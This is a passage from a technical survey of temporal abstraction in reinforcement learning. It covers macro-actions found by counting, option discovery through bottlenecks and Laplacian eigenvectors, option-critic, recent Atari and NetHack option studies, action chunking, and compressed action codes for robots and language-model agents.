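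The macros also helped on unseen tasks. In one test, agents moved along a chain of states with a reward of 10 at the near end and 1,000 at the far end. Garcia and colleagues found macros using four chains and tested them on 20 new ones. Agents with only primitive actions tended to settle for the smaller reward because random moves rarely reached the far end, while agents with macros reached both ends early in training.

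On three harder groups of tasks, macros improved the average return during training by 14% to 21%. On new 60 × 60 mazes, the return rose from −2,355 to −2,017, but this difference is smaller than the reported margins of about ±640. On Lunar Lander, where the terrain and landing pad change from task to task, the return rose from −314 to −247. The macros also outperformed two methods of learning options, though Garcia and colleagues note that those methods are not well suited to environments whose layout changes.

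Researchers in automated planning have an advantage because every plan they record is a solution. In *Mining useful Macro-actions in Planning* (2018), Castellanos-Paez, Pellier and colleagues searched the solutions to 1,000 problems in each of six domains, including stacking blocks and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They kept frequent sequences that were not part of a longer frequent sequence, then tested the planner on 300 new problems per domain. The planner's time score, which compares the shortest known solving time with the time taken, improved by 34% to 595%.

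The researchers got this result by counting a sequence as frequent if it appeared in at least 1% of the plans. Higher thresholds generally gave smaller gains, so some relatively rare sequences were worth keeping. However, the macros lowered plan quality by 12% in Sokoban. Castellanos-Paez and colleagues attribute this to the utility problem, in which adding macros gives the planner more actions to consider at each step.

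An agent can also take its macros from another agent's behaviour. In *Augmenting Policy Learning with Routines Discovered from a Single Demonstration*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2020) recorded one game played by a trained agent and used Sequitur to find repeated action sequences. They scored each sequence by adding one tenth of its length to the number of times it occurred. If two sequences were almost identical, they kept the higher-scoring one, and they then selected the top three.

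An agent trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, did at least as well with these macros as without them in 25 of 33 Atari games. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent trained on 100 easy levels also did better with macros than without them, both on 100 unseen easy levels and on 100 harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the macros had to be recurring sequences. On eight Atari games, they replaced the macros with random excerpts from the same demonstration, keeping the number and lengths the same. The excerpts did worse than the macros, and sequences of random actions did worse still. This is stronger evidence for counting than the earlier Atari results, because the excerpts also came from skilled play and differed from the macros only in how the program selected them.

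Robots pose a further problem because their actions are continuous, so two actions are almost never exactly the same. In *Subwords as Skills*, Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023) first grouped similar actions from a set of demonstrations, using twice as many groups as the robot had independently controlled movements. They then applied byte-pair encoding to the group labels. The resulting "skills" are macros, normally ten actions long.

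Yunis and colleagues kept only 16 macros and gave the agent no primitive actions. In a task of 1,000 steps, the agent makes about 100 choices. They concede that it cannot solve a task that needs a sequence missing from its macros. Larger collections of macros made it harder for a simulated four-legged robot to learn to cross a maze.

The agent received a reward only for reaching the end of the maze or, in another task, for completing a job in a kitchen with a robot arm. Most competing methods received no reward on these tasks. The agent with macros often succeeded, although results varied widely between runs. Finding the macros took about three seconds, compared with 36 hours to train a neural network that generated ten-step sequences. Ten demonstrations from one maze were enough to produce macros that worked in another. In the kitchen, however, a method whose skills used the robot's observations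 did better.

PRISE, which Ruijie Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, also treats finding skills as a sequence compression problem. Yunis and colleagues describe it as similar to their own method, but they used their skills for learning by trial and error, while Zheng and colleagues used theirs for supervised and transfer learning.

### When frequent sequences are not useful

Counting finds any action sequence an agent repeats often, including unhelpful ones. In the maze demonstrations used by Yunis and colleagues, the robot sometimes jittered on the spot. Such movements recur constantly, and a program that counts only actions can't tell that the robot is making no progress, so the researchers removed the jittering before counting.

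Some sequences are also frequent by chance. If an agent moves right half the time, independently of its previous moves, one in eight stretches of three moves will be R R R. A three-step sequence that the agent needs once in a 1,000-step episode will rank far below R R R, even if the task is impossible without it. Discarding repeats that save little space, as Christodoulou and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because space saved doesn't measure how much reward a sequence brings either.

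Counting only successful behaviour removes some bad habits, but it can make an agent too narrow. In *Action abstractions for amortized sampling*, Boussif, Ezzine and colleagues (2024) studied this in agents that build objects step by step, such as strings of bits, graphs and RNA sequences. At intervals during training, they applied byte-pair encoding to objects the agent had recently built, and optionally to earlier high-reward objects. They then added the resulting macros to the action set.

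One study compared A2C and SAC with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. A GFlowNet should therefore keep producing many different good objects instead of concentrating on the best one. Macros helped GFlowNets discover distinct groups of high-reward objects faster on every task. They also helped A2C and SAC on a grid task, but made both worse at finding good RNA sequences.

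Boussif and colleagues suggest that A2C and SAC got stuck in a feedback loop. Once the agent finds a good object, it builds that object repeatedly, and the program turns much of the action sequence that builds it into a macro. The agent then builds the same object more often, so the next count includes more pieces of it.

The macros fit this explanation. When the program added one macro at a time, the average macro from a GFlowNet appeared in 69% of the known high-reward RNA sequences. The average was 29% for SAC and 23% for A2C, both below the 31% for macros from an agent that acted at random. Longer macros appear in fewer sequences, so differences in length may explain part of the gap.

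Macros found on one RNA task also helped agents discover more high-reward groups on two related tasks, and those from GFlowNets were the most useful on average. The macros transferred well when the program had added them one at a time, but poorly when it had replaced the whole set at each count. Boussif and colleagues suspect that replacing them all at once gave the agent too little time to adapt.

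The timing of the count also matters, because early in training the record consists mostly of random moves. A later record is more reliable, but by then the agent has less left to learn on the same task. Garcia and colleagues avoided this trade-off by using the macros on new tasks, which works only if the agent has related tasks to solve and has already learned some of them well.

Christodoulou and colleagues took their first SAC macros after about 30,000 steps, and the agent had deliberately acted at random for the first 20,000. The program chose the agent's best episodes, but even these were probably poor after so little learning. The macros still improved almost every game, so the agent may have gained mainly from making longer moves, whatever the moves contained. The researchers did not test random macros of the same lengths, so their results cannot rule this out. Zhao and colleagues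 also took macros from a less trained agent, with 1 million steps of training instead of 10 million. Performance fell, but the macros remained useful.

An agent can also be encouraged to repeat action sequences without storing any macros. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, by Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, reduces an agent's reward when its latest action makes the recent sequence harder to compress. This agent learned faster than SAC on most of eight simulated control tasks and matched it on the rest. Many of the tasks, such as walking and running, have naturally rhythmic solutions. The agent still chooses every action in response to the state, and its action set does not grow, but it has no stored macros that another agent could use.

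Even with good behaviour and good timing, counting actions can miss what different runs have in common. Suppose the successful routes U U R, R R R U and L U lead to the same doorway from different parts of a room. No sequence of two or more moves appears in all three, so the program finds no macro for reaching the door. To recognise the doorway as a common destination, the program must also look at the states the agent passed through.

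## Learning options from states and rewards

Once a program records states as well as actions, it can choose a doorway shared by several routes as a destination. The agent can then learn an option that reaches the doorway from anywhere in the room. Other methods adjust the options directly to earn more reward, without using destinations.

### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state that an agent nearly always passes through on its way from one part of an environment to another. In *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning*, Bacon and Precup (2018) relate this idea to a 1989 heuristic by Iba. The heuristic starts and ends macros at peaks in an evaluation function, which scores how promising each state looks.

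Suppose two rooms of 5 × 5 cells share a single doorway. The agent starts in the left room, and its goal is in the right one. Every successful run crosses the doorway, while most failed runs end in the left room. A program can therefore find the doorway by looking for cells that are common in successful runs and rare in failed ones. The starting cell appears in every successful run, but the program rules it out because it appears in every failed run too.

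This method works only after the agent has reached the goal several times. An alternative is to draw a graph in which each cell is a node and each possible move is a link. In 2008, Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto proposed scoring each node by its betweenness, which is high if many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it. The 50 cells besides the doorway form 1,225 pairs. In 625 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms, so every shortest path between them runs through the doorway. Very few shortest paths run through a cell in the corner of a room.

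To turn the doorway into an option, the program gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching it and trains a policy on that reward alone.

Bacon and Precup note that bottleneck methods need a lot of data. The graph methods also have to approximate the whole graph before they can search it, which is hard while the agent is still learning or when states are continuous. A doorway also isn't necessarily useful for the task. The options that kept Jong's agent away from its goal all led to doorways.

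### Following the slowest-changing values

A second way to use the graph is to look for values that change as little as possible from one state to the next. In a smaller pair of rooms, for example, states 1, 2 and 3 are in the left room and states 4, 5 and 6 are in the right. The agent can move between any two states in the same room in one step, but it can change rooms only between 3 and 4.

The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W. W contains a 1 for every pair of states that are one step apart and 0 elsewhere, and D contains each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of values u, one per state, that satisfies

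Σ [u(s) − u(s′)] = λ · u(s)

for every state s, where the sum runs over its neighbours s′. The eigenvalue λ is small if neighbouring states have similar values. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to a list in which every state has the same value, which is no use for telling states apart. Here the next is about 0.44:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 5 |
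| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

For state 1, the differences from its neighbours are 0 and 0.44, which add up to 0.44 × 1, as the equation requires. The remaining eigenvalues are 3 or more, so no other pattern on this graph varies nearly as slowly.

The values differ little within a room and jump at the crossing. An option can therefore learn to change rooms if its reward for each step is the change in value, u(s′) − u(s). Going from state 6 to state 1 by way of 4 and 3 earns 0.44 + 1.12 + 0.44 = 2. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. A second option with the opposite reward learns to go from left to right. Larger environments have several slow eigenvectors, and each gives two options.

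Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed options of this kind in 2017. They can be learned without any reward from the task, unlike options found by counting successful runs. A video game has too many states for a program to list, so a neural network estimates the values from screen images. Training pushes the network to give similar values to images close together in time, and keeps its outputs from duplicating one another.

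The network can learn only about places the agent has already visited, so researchers repeat the process. The agent explores, the network estimates slow values from that experience, and the resulting options take the agent further, where it gathers new experience for the network.

### Option-critic

Bacon and Precup object to choosing subgoals in advance, because options that are each best for their own subgoal may not produce the best behaviour for the whole task. In 2017, they and Jean Harb introduced option-critic, which instead trains options on the task's own reward. The researcher sets the number of options, and the agent learns each option's policy and termination rule while learning which option to choose.

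Option-critic relies on nearly the same arrival value as intra-option learning:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · V(s′)

The only change is that V(s′), the average value of choosing afresh in s′, replaces the value of the best option. Let J be the agent's expected discounted reward, θ the adjustable parameters of the option's policy and φ those of its termination rule. The gradient for the policy is

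∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, o, a) ]

with the derivatives taken with respect to θ. Here Q(s, o, a) is the value of taking primitive action a while option o is running, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted arrival value. Following this gradient makes an action more likely the more reward it brings. The reward counts even if the agent earns it after the option has ended, so each option learns to serve the whole task.

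The gradient for termination, taken with respect to φ, is

∇J = −E[ ∇β(s′) · (Q(s′, o) − V(s′)) ]

The gradient for β, the probability of stopping, follows from the arrival value, which changes by V(s′) − Q(s′, o) for each unit increase in β. The gradient lowers β when continuing is worth more than choosing again and raises it when continuing is worth less. This is a gradual version of Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule, which stops an option outright when another choice is worth more.

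### Options that shrink or take over

Options trained this way often shrink until they last one step. If the agent always picks the best option, V(s′) is the highest value available, so Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is never above zero. The gradient can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Small errors in the estimates also make some other option look slightly better at almost every step. The task's reward doesn't favour longer options, because the agent can stop an option and immediately choose it again without losing reward.

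In the other common failure, one option takes over the whole task. All the options pursue the same reward, and each has a policy flexible enough to attempt the whole task alone. If one does slightly better early on, the agent chooses it more often, so it gets more training and its lead grows, while the others hardly improve. Either failure leaves the agent behaving like an ordinary one that has no options.

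In 2018 Harb, Bacon and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost to counter the first failure. The agent pays a small amount, η, whenever it ends an option and chooses again. Stopping is then worth V(s′) − η, and the termination gradient becomes

∇J = −E[ ∇β(s′) · (Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η) ]

Suppose continuing is worth 9.8 and choosing again is worth 10. Without a cost, the difference is −0.2, so the option becomes more likely to stop. Adding a cost of η = 0.5 raises this to 0.3, so the option becomes less likely to stop. With this cost, it becomes more likely to stop only where the value of choosing again is more than 0.5 above the value of continuing.

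The researcher has to choose η. If it is too high, the agent keeps running whichever option it picked first, which causes the second failure. The cost makes options run longer but does not give them different purposes.

Option-critic also depends on finding some reward. Until it does, its value estimates contain no information about the task, and neither gradient can improve the options. Games with rare rewards are therefore a natural test for methods that choose destinations using something other than reward.

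### Discovered options in Atari games

A fair test of options would compare an agent that uses them with an ordinary agent given the same experience and computation. None of the four 2026 studies described below reports matching computation, so at best they show that options improve performance when experience is equal.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer on ten games known for difficult exploration or long delays before reward. One network learns five slow features of the screen, a second learns two options for each feature, and a third learns the values of the ten options and 18 primitive actions from the game's score. All three train together on the same stream of play.

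Each option has a 20% chance of stopping at every step instead of a learned termination rule, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. When the agent starts an option, it stores that choice for learning, but it records the remaining steps as primitive actions. It can therefore use options to reach a place and later learn to get there without them. In one run of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent strongly preferred options just after it found a new room and returned to primitive actions as the room became familiar.

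Wayfarer played each game five times, for 200 million frames each time. Rainbow and IQN, from which Wayfarer takes much of its design, are ordinary agents with published results for the same number of frames. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and collects experience from several copies of it at once. The table gives the median score over the runs for five of the games.

| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
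|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

Wayfarer did far better than the two ordinary agents, Rainbow and IQN, in the first three games, where reward is hard to find. It did much worse than they did in *Beam Rider*, a shooting game, and worse than random play in *Skiing*. Rainbow and IQN had somewhat easier settings, such as a smaller set of actions, so easier settings don't explain Wayfarer's gains. But neither agent has a special method for seeking out new places, and Lintunen and Machado did not compare Wayfarer with an ordinary agent that earns extra reward for novelty.

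Their best evidence for the options is a comparison with the same agent without them. Scores were normalised so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. After 100 million frames and three runs per game, the full agent's score was 2.51 times as high by the median, 1.21 times by the mean, and 1.44 times by an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The full agent therefore did better with equal experience, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of average. The full agent also trains two networks that an agent without options does not need, and this extra training may account for some of the gain, as replay did in Jong and colleagues' grid world.

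Another variant used the options only to explore and never learned their values. It was competitive in the games hardest to explore but worse overall, so the options probably helped with more than exploration.

The researchers also switched off termination to see where individual options led. In *Private Eye*, one option reached a gun that takes about 600 correct primitive actions to obtain. During training, an agent relying on this option would have had to choose it about 120 times in a row, because each choice lasts only five steps on average. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two options from an agent that had seen only the first room avoided enemies and used ropes or ladders in other rooms. These examples don't show how often options transfer, because the researchers selected them.

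### Leaving out irrelevant parts of the screen

An agent can't always affect a slow feature. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a road, the slowest feature of the raw screen followed the two slowest cars. An option based on this feature would earn reward when the cars moved, whatever the agent did. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the network to predict, from two screens in the same run, which action the agent took just after the first. The cars' positions don't help with this prediction, and with this added training the slowest feature followed the player's vertical position.

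Some details are within the agent's control but still have nothing to do with the subgoal. If a robot learns to grab a cup from a cluttered table and its subgoal is an exact image of success, it has to put every other object back in the same place too. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, define each subgoal on only part of the image:

1. The agent explores with a small extra reward for novelty. If a state's estimated novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the program considers it as a subgoal.
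2. The program picks one or more less novel states from the same run for comparison.
3. It tests which parts of the image account for the difference. In the simpler version, it replaces one object at a time with its counterpart from the duller image and checks whether the novelty estimate falls.
4. It creates an option that earns a reward and stops when the important parts match, whatever the rest of the image contains.

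The study tested the new method in two grid worlds and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one grid world, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, and in the other it had to pick up and deliver a passenger. The study compared the method with two ordinary agents, one that explored by taking occasional random actions and one that earned extra reward for novelty. A third comparison agent learned options in the same way as the new method, but its subgoals had to match the whole image.

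Over five runs per task, the agent using options with partial subgoals had the best final scores on all three tasks. This is a stronger test of exploration than the Atari comparison because one of the ordinary agents also sought novelty. But the agent with options also trained a separate set of option policies, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only that agent used a pretrained model to divide images into objects. The grid worlds needed only a simple method of finding outlines, so the gains there did not depend on the pretrained model.

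Bagaria and colleagues also gave both option agents the same fixed set of novel states in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so neither could benefit from finding better subgoals. The agent with partial subgoals scored about 1,100, while the one that matched whole images scored 0. The whole-image test allowed almost no difference in any pixel, so a change in the score or number of lives could make it fail. A looser test might have narrowed the gap.

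Some partial subgoals were still useless because they depended on the positions of moving enemies, which the agent cannot control. The agent had accumulated around 200 options in *Montezuma's Revenge* when their number began to level off.

### Combining rewards in NetHack

Researchers can also specify what the options should pursue and leave the agent to learn how and when to use them. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, did this in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes a successful human player tens of thousands of turns. They supplied five rewards, for revealing more of the map, returning to a higher level of the dungeon, improving armour, eating and gaining experience.

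An earlier method, Scalable Option Learning (SOL), has one option for each reward. In the new method, a controller gives every reward one of three weights and chooses how long to pursue the weighted sum, from 1 to 128 steps. With five rewards, there are 243 possible combinations of weights. A single lower-level policy takes the weights as input, so it can learn mixed behaviour that neither reward would produce alone, such as exploring while making detours for food.

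Each agent trained for 40 billion steps, with five runs per method. The hierarchical agent was slower at first than PPO, a standard non-hierarchical algorithm, but overtook it after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher score for exploring the map. It also beat SOL and a version of PPO with extra rewards at fixed weights. It found the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch reached by going back up a level, about twice as often as the next best agent.

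The controller and the lower-level policy share most of one network, and the agents used the same PPO settings. This study therefore comes closest of the four to comparing agents at equal computation, although the researchers did not measure computation. They also could not try all 81 combinations of extra rewards they considered for PPO, so a better fixed combination may exist.

To test whether the controller helped by planning further ahead, Matthews and colleagues varied its discount factor in runs of 8 billion steps, but this made little difference. A controller with a factor close to 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its value, outperformed PPO with a factor of 0.9995, which leaves about 95%. They conclude that the hierarchy mainly improved exploration, as Nachum and colleagues had found with simulated robots. Their method's scores generally rose as they increased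 the number of rewards from two to five, whereas SOL's fell as it gained options.

### Planning with options while learning them

More options give an agent more to try, but a model of their effects can rule out many of them in advance. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) built AgentOWL on this idea in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*. Researchers give the agent a list of goals, such as touching a particular ladder, and it learns one option for each. An option can call any option the agent has already learned.

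AgentOWL's model predicts which goals will be satisfied after an option ends, but not the steps in between. A language model writes short programs describing when each option might succeed, and AgentOWL weights these programs to fit its experience. It then practises inside the model in episodes of at most four choices. At first this practice guides all its behaviour in the real game, but it gradually switches to a policy learned from real experience. If AgentOWL has no reliable way to reach a goal, the language model proposes an easier goal to complete first.

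In *Montezuma's Revenge*, AgentOWL mastered all 18 goals within a million steps in each of three runs. Mastery meant succeeding in more than half of the last 100 attempts. Two ordinary agents were still at 13 goals after 5 million steps. An agent with options but no model also stopped at 13, so on this measure the options gave no advantage without a model to plan with. In some environments, the ordinary agents were ahead early in training.

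The goals came in order of difficulty. With a random order, AgentOWL mastered an average of 16.7 goals after 5 million steps, still more than the other agents mastered with goals ordered by difficulty. It also generalised better in a simulated block-stacking task, though the test used only one starting layout it had not trained on. AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts from that layout, compared with 73 for an ordinary agent.

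AgentOWL's advantage over ordinary agents holds when both take the same number of steps in the environment, but the ordinary agents had no language model. AgentOWL also took as input a list of objects and their positions instead of a screen image. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more computation to reduce the experience it needs, which is worthwhile only when computation is easier to get than data. Training still takes more computation as the number of goals grows, and they limit the method to fewer than 100 goals.

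## Composite actions learned inside neural networks

A macro found by counting is an explicit list of actions, and an option usually has its own policy. A neural network can hold composite actions less explicitly. Its weights generate a series of actions from an input when the agent needs one, without storing a list of steps beforehand. The input may be just the current state or may include a learned code that represents a kind of behaviour.

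### Several actions from one observation

Simulated robots usually make decisions very quickly. A standard humanoid task allows 15 milliseconds per step, while people need at least 150 milliseconds to react. In *Overcoming Slow Decision Frequencies in Continuous Control*, Patel and Siegelmann (2025) trained agents to manage with fewer decisions. In their method, Sequence Reinforcement Learning (SRL), the policy takes in one state and outputs the next J actions one at a time, using each action as an input for the next. The agent then carries out the sequence open-loop, without responding to new states, and stops after J actions.

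A single reward for the whole sequence would reveal little about which of its actions were good. Recorded experience can't fill the gap, because changing the first action changes every state that follows. SRL therefore trains two more networks, a model that predicts the next state and a critic that estimates the value of a single action in a given state. Each update to the policy has four steps:

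1. The policy proposes J actions from a recorded state.
2. The model predicts the state after each action.
3. The critic scores each action in the state where the agent would take it.
4. The policy's weights change so as to raise the total score, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

The critic itself learns only from real experience. Once training ends, the agent needs neither the critic nor the model.

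Patel and Siegelmann trained SRL agents with J set to 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 11 control tasks and compared them with SAC, which outputs one action at a time and repeats it until the next decision. They scored each agent by its average performance over a range of decision frequencies. On the humanoid task, SRL with 16 actions scored 0.46, while the best SAC agent scored 0.18. On the ant, a four-legged robot, the scores were 0.54 and 0.16. These scores measure how well an agent copes with infrequent decisions, and don't show that deciding less often is better. When each SAC agent was tested at the decision frequency it was trained on, the one that decided at every step performed best on every task except Swimmer.

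Long sequences failed where small errors grow quickly. When the agent had to keep a double pendulum upright, SRL scored 0.13 with four-action sequences and 0.02 with 16-action sequences. Patel and Siegelmann suspect that the model's predictions were too inaccurate for this task. On Swimmer, repeating one action 16 times worked better than SRL's varied sequences, apparently because repetition helped the agent explore.

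An agent can also use the same model to plan during execution, predicting each state so that the policy can choose the next action. SRL scored much higher than this kind of planning on the humanoid (0.46 versus 0.18) but lower on a single pendulum (0.44 versus 0.63). Patel and Siegelmann suggest that step-by-step predictions drift in environments that are hard to model, whereas SRL learns the sequence as a whole.

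### Valuing a whole chunk

Robots trained to imitate people often use a policy that outputs a short sequence of actions, called an "action chunk", instead of one action. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, applied this technique to reinforcement learning and called it Q-chunking. Their agents first learn from recorded behaviour and then train in the environment. The critic takes a state and a chunk of h actions as input and learns from the SMDP equation, with a chunk in place of an option. Each update therefore uses the rewards from all h steps and passes value back h steps at once.

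An ordinary critic can also use h-step rewards, but its value estimates become biased when the recorded actions differ from those the current policy would take. Suppose a recording shows a robot carrying a cup to a shelf and then dropping it. A two-step update lowers the ordinary critic's value for carrying the cup, even if the current policy would then put it down safely. A chunked critic lowers the value of "carry, then drop" but not of "carry, then put down". Li and colleagues therefore call their estimate unbiased, and *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents chunked critics as a remedy for this bias.

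The remedy is less complete if whoever produced the recordings reacted to events within the chunk. Suppose a person pushes a door, steps forward if it opens and pushes again if it sticks. In the recordings, "push, step forward" always leads through the door. A robot that runs the same chunk open-loop will walk into the door whenever it sticks. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025), which claims the first formal analysis of chunking in Q-learning, quantifies the resulting bias and gives a condition under which chunked updates are guaranteed to outperform ordinary multi-step updates.

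The main version of Q-chunking samples several chunks from a network that imitates the recordings and runs the one with the highest estimated value. Another version, based on an algorithm called FQL, trains a policy to choose chunks with high estimated values while staying close to the imitated behaviour. Li and colleagues tested both with chunks of five actions on 25 robot-arm tasks, where the agent received reward only for success. They also tested a variant of each that chose one action at a time. The table gives success rates in percent after a million steps of practice.

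| Way of choosing | Unit chosen | Value update | All 25 tasks | Five tasks with four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples | One action | One step | 63 | 12 |
| Best of several samples | One action | Several steps | 50 | 0 |
| Best of several samples | Chunk | Five steps | 86 | 73 |
| FQL | One action | One step | 58 | 3 |
| FQL | One action | Several steps | 57 | 36 |
| FQL | Chunk | Five steps | 86 | 77 |

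Neither faster updates nor chunks alone explain the gain. Agents with multi-step updates and single actions did no better overall than those with one-step updates. When Li and colleagues added chunks to RLPD, an algorithm that doesn't have to stay close to the recordings, its overall success rate fell from 67% to 61%. A chunk seems to help when it resembles something a competent operator did. Early in training, the arm paused less often with chunks than without them and reached a wider range of positions, which fits the earlier finding by Nachum and colleagues that hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration.

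The drawback of chunking is that the agent can't react until the chunk ends. On tasks with three cubes, success improved as chunks grew to ten actions. With chunks of 25, the agent learned faster at first but ended with a lower success rate, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that very long chunks either make the agent too slow to react or are too hard for the network to predict, but the experiment doesn't show which. They also warn that chunking may work poorly when a robot needs rapid feedback, and say they know of no way to choose the chunk length except by trying several on each task.

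### A codebook of human movements

SRL and Q-chunking generate a sequence of actions from scratch at each decision point. A codebook instead gives the agent a small, numbered set of learned vectors (lists of numbers) to choose from, each representing a type of movement. An encoder network compresses a recorded movement into a vector, and the program replaces that vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. If the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the program replaces the vector with entry 1, which is (1, 0). A decoder network then turns the entry back into actions.

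In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) used macro-actions learned from human demonstrations to make a simulated hand move more like a person's. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, so a nine-step movement takes 216 numbers if each degree of freedom needs one command per step. Their method, HiMAQ, reduces this to a choice among 64 codes in its larger version. It learns the codes from 25 demonstrations per task, with a tenth of them kept for testing.

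HiMAQ uses two codebooks, a fine one with 64 entries and a coarse one with 16. The encoder takes the current state and a recorded sequence of actions. HiMAQ matches the encoder's output to a fine entry, then matches that entry to the nearest coarse one. The decoder takes the coarse entry and the state, and outputs the whole sequence. Training reduces the difference between the decoded and recorded actions, while other terms in the loss keep the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries close together.

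In the second stage, the agent uses reinforcement learning to learn which of the 64 codes to choose in each state. The decoder expands the code into a sequence of actions, which the hand carries out without any adjustment for how the state changes along the way. The sequence again ends after a fixed number of steps, either eight or nine depending on the learning algorithm. Because the same code can produce different movements from different starting positions, it is more adaptable than a stored macro when the agent chooses it, but it is no more responsive to changes in the state once the movement begins.

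Luqman and colleagues compared HiMAQ with MAQ, an earlier version with a single codebook, on four tasks, including opening a door and hammering a nail. They paired each method with three learning algorithms. HiMAQ raised the average success rate from 39% to 68% with IQL, from 28% to 32% with SAC and from 52% to 61% with RLPD. About three quarters of the IQL gain came from the hammer task, where success rose from zero to 87%. Halving the size of the fine codebook cut success on that task to 27%.

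The benefit of the second codebook is also hard to explain. The decoder receives only the coarse entry, so the 64 codes can produce at most 16 different movements from any one state. This conflicts with Luqman and colleagues' explanation that the second codebook captures finer variations in movement. When they had the RLPD agent choose directly among the 16 coarse entries, with the same decoder, success fell from 61% to 51%. The extra codes can't have given this agent any new movements, so they must have affected how it learned to choose.

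Restricting an agent to human movements can lower its reward. RLPD without a codebook succeeded in 68% of attempts on average, more than with either version, and hammered the nail every time, but it looked less human. When 22 people saw two clips side by side and had to pick out the human, they mistook RLPD for the human 25% of the time and RLPD with HiMAQ 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers drew each clip from an agent's best five runs out of 25, so typical behaviour may have been easier to tell from a human's.

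### Short codes for a language model's words

Language-model agents act by writing text, and much of it is routine. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, replaced common phrases with single new symbols in the model's vocabulary. Their method, LAR, begins by counting. It collects phrases of two to six words from the agent's past runs, discards the rare ones and measures how predictable the next word is. The measure is entropy in bits:

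H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of a phrase's occurrences that are followed by a particular word, and the sum runs over every word that follows the phrase. H is 0 if the same word always comes next and 3 if eight words follow equally often. LAR ranks phrases by frequency divided by H + 1, so a phrase that occurs 4,000 times with an entropy of 3 scores 1,000. It removes near-duplicates and keeps about 100 to 1,000 phrases, depending on the task.

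The model then learns what the symbols mean. A frozen copy reads the original text, while a second copy reads the version with symbols. Training adjusts the new symbols and some added weights, about 0.1% of the total, until the second copy makes the same predictions as the first wherever their texts match. The second copy therefore has to treat each symbol as if it had read the full phrase. Matching the first copy's predictions is the only training signal, with no reward for completing a task and no separate term for writing a symbol at the right moment.

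Unlike HiMAQ, LAR has no decoder to expand its symbols. The model processes a symbol like any other word and goes straight on to the next, so there is no stopping rule either. Most of these symbols are not full composite actions, because a symbol normally replaces only part of the text around a single tool call. But Huang and colleagues count every written token as a decision, so by their definition the symbols do shorten the sequence of choices.

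In tests with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answering trivia questions, writing code and using websites, LAR reduced the number of tokens by between 3% and 27%. Accuracy improved in five of the six combinations of model and task. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on trivia rose from 67.4% to 80.1%, but it reached 77.8% with ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting.

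Shorter text was not the main cause of the higher accuracy. When the researchers padded the compressed text back to its original length, Qwen3-8B still scored 79.6% on trivia, although most of its gain on the website task disappeared. LAR also gave the models extra training on examples from these tasks, so a model with the same training but no symbols would be a more direct control.

Symbols learned on one set of tasks carried over to other tasks of the same kind. Huang and colleagues applied symbols learned from trivia and coding tasks to three new benchmarks, and the models beat ReAct in four of six comparisons. A single set of symbols for all three kinds of task worked less well. It saved fewer tokens in five of six cases, and Qwen3-8B wrote 11.5% more tokens on the website task.

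Compressing more of the text into symbols raised the agent's accuracy up to a point, but accuracy dropped sharply once symbols began to replace search queries and names. A search tool needs the actual words of a query, so it can't use a symbol that stands for several possible queries.

The entropy test is meant to prevent this, but its 10-bit threshold is so loose that it admits a phrase followed equally often by a thousand different words. A phrase that occurs n times can have an entropy of at most log₂ n, so on the coding task, where ten occurrences were enough, no phrase seen fewer than 1,024 times could fail the test. Search queries probably stayed in plain text mainly because each one was rare.

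### Steering one network with another

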